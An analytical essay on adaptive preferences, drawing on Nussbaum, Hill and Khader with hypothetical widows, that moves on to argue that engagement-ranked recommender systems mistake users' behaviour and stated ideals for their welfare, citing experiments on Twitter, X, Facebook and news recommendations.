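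Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too many adjusted preferences. Children who long to fly like birds get over it, and are probably better off. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world and adjusted her hopes to her voice. The account also misses many of the cases that worried Sen, because it covers only people who stop wanting something they used to want, as the fox did with the grapes. A girl who has always eaten after her brothers may never have wanted a bigger share.

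Sen's examples include such lifelong habits, but they all concern basic goods such as health and nutrition. Nussbaum argues that this separates harmful adaptation from the sensible kind, and that we can't draw the line without a view about what people are entitled to. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and being safe from violence. On this view, a widow who no longer expects enough to eat has lost something that a would-be opera singer has not. An economist who draws the line this way can't apply it by consulting the widow's preferences, and has to defend the list itself.

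Other philosophers locate the fault in how a person regards herself. In *Servility and Self-Respect*, Thomas Hill described a deferential wife who wears the clothes her husband likes and moves wherever his career takes him. She seldom forms wishes of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and believes that serving her family is a woman's proper role. Hill thought she was servile because she failed to understand or value her own moral rights. A wife who did the same things while knowing she was entitled to refuse would not be servile.

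Jean Hampton made a related argument in *Selflessness and the Loss of Self* that constantly giving to others is not always admirable, though we tend to praise it. A sacrifice is worth admiring only if the person making it has interests of her own and a sense that they matter. If she has lost track of them, she is letting other people use her more than she is giving something up.

Hill and Hampton were writing about morality and self-respect, and their claims don't translate directly into claims about welfare. The wife in Hill's example may live comfortably with a husband who happens to like the same cities she does. If welfare is happiness, she may be doing very well. A woman who knows her rights, however, may be going hungry because she has nowhere else to live.

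### Bargains that outsiders mistake for submission

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* argues that many people who seem to have accepted deprivation know their own interests and are making the best of poor options. A woman may go along with an unfair norm in one part of life to get something she needs in another. In the example of the 100 rupees, the wife who sees her interests clearly still settles for 40 because the alternative is 20. Her consent shows that she prefers 40 to 20, but not that she thinks 40 is her fair share or that she would turn down 50.

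Anyone who overlooks this may treat a practical difficulty as a defect in the woman's mind. Suppose a wife hands over her wages without a word because her husband hits her if she doesn't. A development worker who doesn't know the reason might send her on a course to raise her self-esteem, and the course might even do harm if she applied it at home.

It isn't always clear which description fits. Nussbaum tells of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage, especially while she thought she might still have children. She had always thought the abuse was bad, and she later left and began helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Her staying looks like a bargain, but Nussbaum adds that Vasanti had seen abuse as something wives have to put up with, not as a violation of her rights, so her ideas changed as well as her circumstances.

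Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's examples, worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did the housework. According to Nussbaum, none of this struck Jayamma as wrong, but she also knew it wouldn't change and didn't waste energy on getting upset. She might have been just as quiet if she had thought the arrangement grossly unfair but seen no use in saying so.

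Critics of Nussbaum's approach ask what entitles feminists to tell other women what to want. She rejects the view that all existing preferences deserve equal weight, but also the view that they don't matter once we have worked out what is good. Under her list of capabilities, governments should make sure that people *can* be well nourished, for example, but leave them free to fast.

She also relies on what women say after their lives have changed. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, washed more often and kept flies off their food. They were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have gone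 back.

When Nussbaum asked the women what had changed most, they replied immediately, "as if in chorus", that they were cleaner now. They might have learned to give that answer, but they also went on to pester officials for a water supply, which people who are merely repeating a lesson don't usually do. The programme may not have changed their deeper preferences much. Perhaps they would always have chosen clean water over dirty water, and only needed to find out that dirty water was making them ill and that someone might do something about it.

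### Commitment, bargain or lowered expectations

In a hypothetical case, three widows each live with a married son and eat one plain meal a day. Asha does it as a religious observance. Bina does it because her relatives would make her leave if she asked for more. Charu does it because she thinks good food is wasted on a widow. A survey of what they eat would not distinguish between them, but other evidence might.

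| Evidence | Asha: commitment | Bina: bargain | Charu: lowered sense of her claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a secure pension and a room of her own | Keeps her observance | Eats more | May eat no more at first |
| An interviewer asks her in private | Says it is hard but right | Says she is hungry | Says she doesn't need more |
| She meets widows who eat normally | Respects their choice and keeps to hers | Learns nothing new about what she wants | May start to wonder why she doesn't |
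| A nurse examines her | May be undernourished | May be undernourished | May be undernourished |

The most useful evidence is usually what a woman does when she gets better options, but the options have to be real. If Bina's son collects her pension, or she expects the payments to stop after the next election, she will go on eating one meal a day and look exactly like Asha. Paid work can also fail to give a woman real options, as it did for the lace makers. Charu may look like Asha for months after she moves into her own room, so a researcher who visits only once could mistake a habit for a principle. And if Asha gives up her observance after ten years in a city, that doesn't prove it was never sincere, because her faith may have changed.

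Private interviews work best for bargains, because Bina has something to say that she can't say in front of her daughter-in-law. They help less with Charu, who believes what she says and would say it to anyone. An interviewer could instead ask Charu what a widower should eat, or what she would want her own daughter to eat if she were widowed. If Charu says that both should eat properly, she is applying a rule to herself that she wouldn't apply to people she cares about. If she says that every widow should eat as she does, she may have a conviction like Asha's, or she may have learned to think little of widows in general, so the interviewer would have to ask her why.

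It is hard to tell from outside which alternatives a person knows about. Charu has probably seen other women eat fish, but she may not know of any widow who eats it without disgrace. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos with an association of self-employed women. Datania said that when poor women saw others like them working in health care, they realised they could learn to do it too.

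A nurse can establish that a woman's health is suffering without relying on what she says about it. The nurse has to examine the woman herself, since a household's income doesn't show how much of it reaches her. Many women are in this position. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* reports that about 55% of Indian women aged sixty and over were widows, while only about 15% of men were widowers. But low weight doesn't reveal a woman's motive. Asha's anaemia harms her as much as Bina's harms Bina, even if Asha's observance matters more to her than her health.

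The motive does affect what would help. Bina needs money that her relatives can't take, or a legal right to stay in the house, and would gain little from being told her worth. Charu might gain more from the company of other widows than from a pension she would spend on her grandchildren. Asha may only want to know which plain foods contain iron.

The woman whose family taught her that high pay is not for women could be like Bina or Charu. Suppose the hospital offers to raise her pay from £45,000 to £60,000 for the same work. If she would accept as long as her family never found out, she has been taking lower pay to keep the peace at home. If she would refuse even then, but would tell her younger sister to accept the same offer, she probably gives her own claims less weight than her sister's.

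## Recommender systems that treat behaviour as benefit

A record of what the three widows ate would not show whether they ate that way because of faith, fear or low expectations. The recommender systems behind shopping sites, news apps and social networks mostly work from records of this kind.

### From a click to a score

Early recommenders asked people for their opinions. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that Netflix first relied on users' star ratings, but it was hard to get people to rate everything they watched. Designers turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking on a headline or buying a product. Most systems now give each kind of behaviour a weight and add up the results to get a measure called engagement.

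Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes how the company chooses which short videos to show. The system collects videos that might interest a user, and a simple model cuts them to between 10 and 100. Other models predict how long she will watch each one and whether she will finish it, like it or hide it. The system combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring videos first. Meta says the system predicts that these videos will provide more value for her.

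The weights matter a great deal. On X, formerly Twitter, a predicted reply has counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a simple system uses only these two signals:

score = chance of a like + (27 × chance of a reply).

A nurse has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and won't reply to it, so the photo scores 0.2. A stranger's false claim about vaccines has a 1% chance of a like from her and a 3% chance of a reply. Because a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the claim scores 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and ranks above the photo. If she replies because she thinks somebody ought to correct the claim, she will probably see more like it. The system may predict her behaviour accurately, but the company is wrong to treat the score as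 a measure of a post's value to her.

Companies have other reasons to rank by engagement. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that people with ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform, and keep returning to it for longer, than people with chronological feeds. Platform veterans writing in Lawfare object that companies don't focus solely on engagement, because a platform must also be healthy and enjoyable to last. That is a fair point about their motives, but returning to a platform is also a choice, and people can make it for reasons other than benefit. The Hamilton Project (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly all the American students who used TikTok or Instagram would pay for access given how many others used them, yet many wished the platforms didn't exist.

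### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform whose operators want to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl while the guest silently hopes the host will take it away.

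In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self until she has had enough, and after each item there is a chance q that she still wants more. Time spent on an item costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. There is also a chance p that an item appeals to the impulsive self, who then goes straight on to the next one. A visit therefore has two parts. She first sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, gaining v − W from each. Her impulsive self then keeps her there for an average of p/(1 − p) more, each of which costs her W:

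items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, she stays away altogether. Say that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The platform then makes its content more "moreish" by raising p:

| p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
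| Higher | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees the user's visits keep getting longer until she suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility, because as long as she benefits at all from her visits, a slightly higher p will lengthen them.

A longer visit can also mean that she is better off. If p stays at 0 and better content raises q to 0.95, she again sees 20 items, but her utility is 20. The length of the visit doesn't distinguish it from the one that was worth nothing to her. Moreish content can also be good for her if it is better content. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.4p, her utility peaks at 11 when p is 0.5. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.93, when her utility is back to zero.

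Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's preferences to be the user's actual ones. That is reasonable for crisps, but the reflective self can have principles. Suppose Hannah watches ten reports about a war because her country sells arms to one side and she thinks voters should know what happens. She isn't tempted, so p is 0, and the model gives her a utility of (2 − 1) × 10 = 10. But if each report is worth 2 to her only because of her principle, her own welfare falls by 1 with each report, or by 10 in all. A platform that removed all temptation could therefore still count this loss as a gain.

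### Temptation and commitment

A tempted user does something she would, on reflection, rather not do, whereas a committed user does what she thinks she should. Watching may leave either of them worse off, but if the app closed after ten minutes, the tempted user might be relieved and the committed user would look for the reports elsewhere.

Much of the work on recommenders and welfare is about temptation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) uses a field experiment to show how easily a platform can increase it. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users eligible to see the clips, and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

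Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. When these users watched the reminders, the system raised its estimate of their interest in celebrities and showed them more. On their account, the campaign corrected the system's estimate of users' preferences and matched users with content better. It probably did improve predictions of what people will watch late at night. But the campaign was based on the premise that these people would be better off asleep, and longer viewing is not evidence against that.

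### Four users acting for other people

Commitment, affection and social roles produce different errors. In these hypothetical cases, people use a platform at least partly for somebody else's sake.

Maya looks after her father, who has dementia. One night she searches for ways to stop him wandering and watches three videos about door alarms to the end. The system infers a strong interest in dementia. By the weekend, it has replaced the gardening videos she used to enjoy with adverts for care homes and films of families saying goodbye. Her father benefits from the alarm, and so does Maya if she sleeps better. The films mostly make her sad, though the platform earns money from the adverts between them. An evening off might help her more than any video, but if her family taught her that a good daughter manages alone, she will never search for respite care. The system may never suggest it either,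 because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a system that rarely shows something gets little evidence of whether the user would respond to it.

Daniel buys a £90 fishing reel for his brother on an account he shares with his wife. The recommender system infers that the household likes fishing and recommends rods to both of them. His brother gains the reel, and Daniel may enjoy giving it, or he may have bought it only because brothers are supposed to remember birthdays. A box marked "this is a gift" would stop the rod recommendations. But if the company used purchases to estimate how much its customers benefit, it would still credit Daniel with at least £90 of benefit. Sharing videos causes a similar confusion. Meta tells users that sending someone a reel, or short video, can help the system show the sender similar content, so if Daniel sends his brother fishing clips, he may start getting them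 himself.

Hannah watched ten war reports out of a sense of duty, and learned enough from them to write to her member of parliament. The system infers that she likes war footage and shows her forty reports the following week. Her letter might help people caught up in the war, but the extra reports cause her a lot of distress and add little that she needs to know. She felt a duty to watch only so much, and a record of her viewing time doesn't show that limit.

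Ruth, who gives to famine relief from duty, sees an appeal and donates £20 of the £50 she sets aside each month. The system infers that she responds to appeals and shows her a dozen more. She gives her remaining £30 to two of them and scrolls past the other ten. She would have given the £30 to someone anyway, so the extra appeals don't increase the £50 that the charities' clients gain. Lena, who gives at the door because refusing feels worse, might leave the same record. Each new appeal puts her in that position again, and a system that maximises donations will tend to select the pictures that make it hardest to refuse.

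### What users say about their feeds

Asking users what they want gives different results from observing their behaviour. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

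Readers liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24), and they made readers feel angrier. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

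Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by the answers. The new feed was happier and less angry than the engagement algorithm's. It was also less partisan and hostile, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility *towards* the other side stayed about the same. This may be partly because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.

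Saying that you want to see something doesn't reveal why. Hannah would say that she wants to see the war reports and that they make her sad. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see and how it made them feel, and their data are public, so another researcher could count how often people want tweets that make them feel bad. Some of these tweets would be sad stories that people enjoy, but others might be like Hannah's war reports.

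Epstein and colleagues compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (average correlation 0.30). But the posts that the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with their values (−0.15), and it moved down posts about caring for others. Reposts matched people's values much better than replies did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values on average. Perhaps people reply in order to object, like the nurse, and the system counts their objections as demand. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this causally, and their records of what individuals did came from only 149 people.

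### Recommending what people ideally want

A common proposal is to follow people's ideals instead of their clicks. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests tuning algorithms away from "wants" and towards "shoulds", for instance by looking at behaviour over a longer period. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranks people's X feeds by the values they say they hold strongly, and tests whether people can recognise the re-ranked feeds.

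Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested whether people benefit from recommendations based on their ideal preferences. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and then got one recommendation, based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or chance. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so the results weren't limited to people who found it appealing.

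For 2,504 participants, the two models favoured different articles. Their average answers, on seven-point scales, were:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People given the ideal articles would also pay about a fifth more for the service. This is good evidence that measures of clicks and enjoyment can both miss something people regard as a benefit. It is weaker evidence that the ideal articles improved their lives, because people answered the questions right after a single article.

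The question about what people would "ideally" read also doesn't say for whose sake. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model a celebrity paternity scandal. Someone who wishes she read more about pensions is probably thinking of herself. Hannah's ideal is to know about a war, and following it could serve her worse than following her clicks. Suppose we could score three videos for her out of ten:

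| | Likely to watch | Ideally wants to watch | Good for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity scandal | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| War report | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Gardening lesson | 4 | 6 | 8 |

An engagement ranking puts the scandal first. A ranking by ideals puts the war report first, although it is the worst of the three for her welfare. The report may still be the right video to show her, because she has asked for it and has a good reason. But the platform would be serving her agency, in Sen's sense, and shouldn't report the result as an improvement in her wellbeing.

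Some evidence suggests that content can be good for public life without being pleasant for the person who sees it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. For one group, the extension added news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.044 standard deviations in this group, but an index of good experiences on the platforms also fell, by 0.068. Neither effect is large, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing across all five algorithms they tested. The participants hadn't asked for more news, so their reactions are only a rough guide to how someone like Hannah fares.

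### Asking separately about value and benefit

Platforms have begun to ask users more questions, though mostly about taste. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which users rate how well a video matches their interests. When the company's older rules identified a video as a true interest, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Maya might well give a dementia video five out of five, because it matches what she needs to know that week. The survey would then confirm the system's inference without showing whether more of these videos would benefit her.

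Other companies let users ask for changes. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* mentions a TikTok slider for more or less of a topic and a YouTube trial in which people type what they want. A slider set to "more" looks the same whether the user enjoys the topic or feels obliged to follow it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to separating these cases by giving people a prompt to consider both what they want to use a feed for and how they want to feel while using it.

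A platform could go further and ask, "How important is it to you to see posts like this?" and then, "Leaving aside your duties and other people, do they do you good?" Hannah might answer "very" and "no". The system could then show her ten reports a week because she wants to be informed, return to gardening posts, and record only the gardening posts as a benefit to her. The second question has the same weakness as the survey questions about expected wellbeing, since people may understand "do you good" differently. It would also miss Maya's need for rest if she sincerely said she didn't need any. Tracking her sleep might reveal that need, but few people would want a video app to do so.

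None of these studies isolates commitment. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that only a few studies examine what a user lost by following a recommendation, rather than what the platform lost by making a poor one. To isolate commitment, researchers would have to record people's motives before changing anything. They could recruit people who watch a lot of distressing news, ask each person why, and halve the amount in the feeds of a randomly chosen group for a month. They would then need to measure each person's mood, sleep and view of her own welfare, and separately what she had learned from the news and done about it.

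At the end, the researchers could show each participant her own results and offer to restore the old feed. Someone who had watched from temptation might see that she had slept better and decline the offer. Someone who knew she had slept better and still asked for the reports back would be giving up some of her own welfare on principle. Some participants should also choose the reduction themselves, because Hannah might feel guilty about deciding to look away but not about a change somebody else made. Stray and colleagues' extension could make such changes on a computer but not in phone apps, where Hannah could easily find the missing reports.
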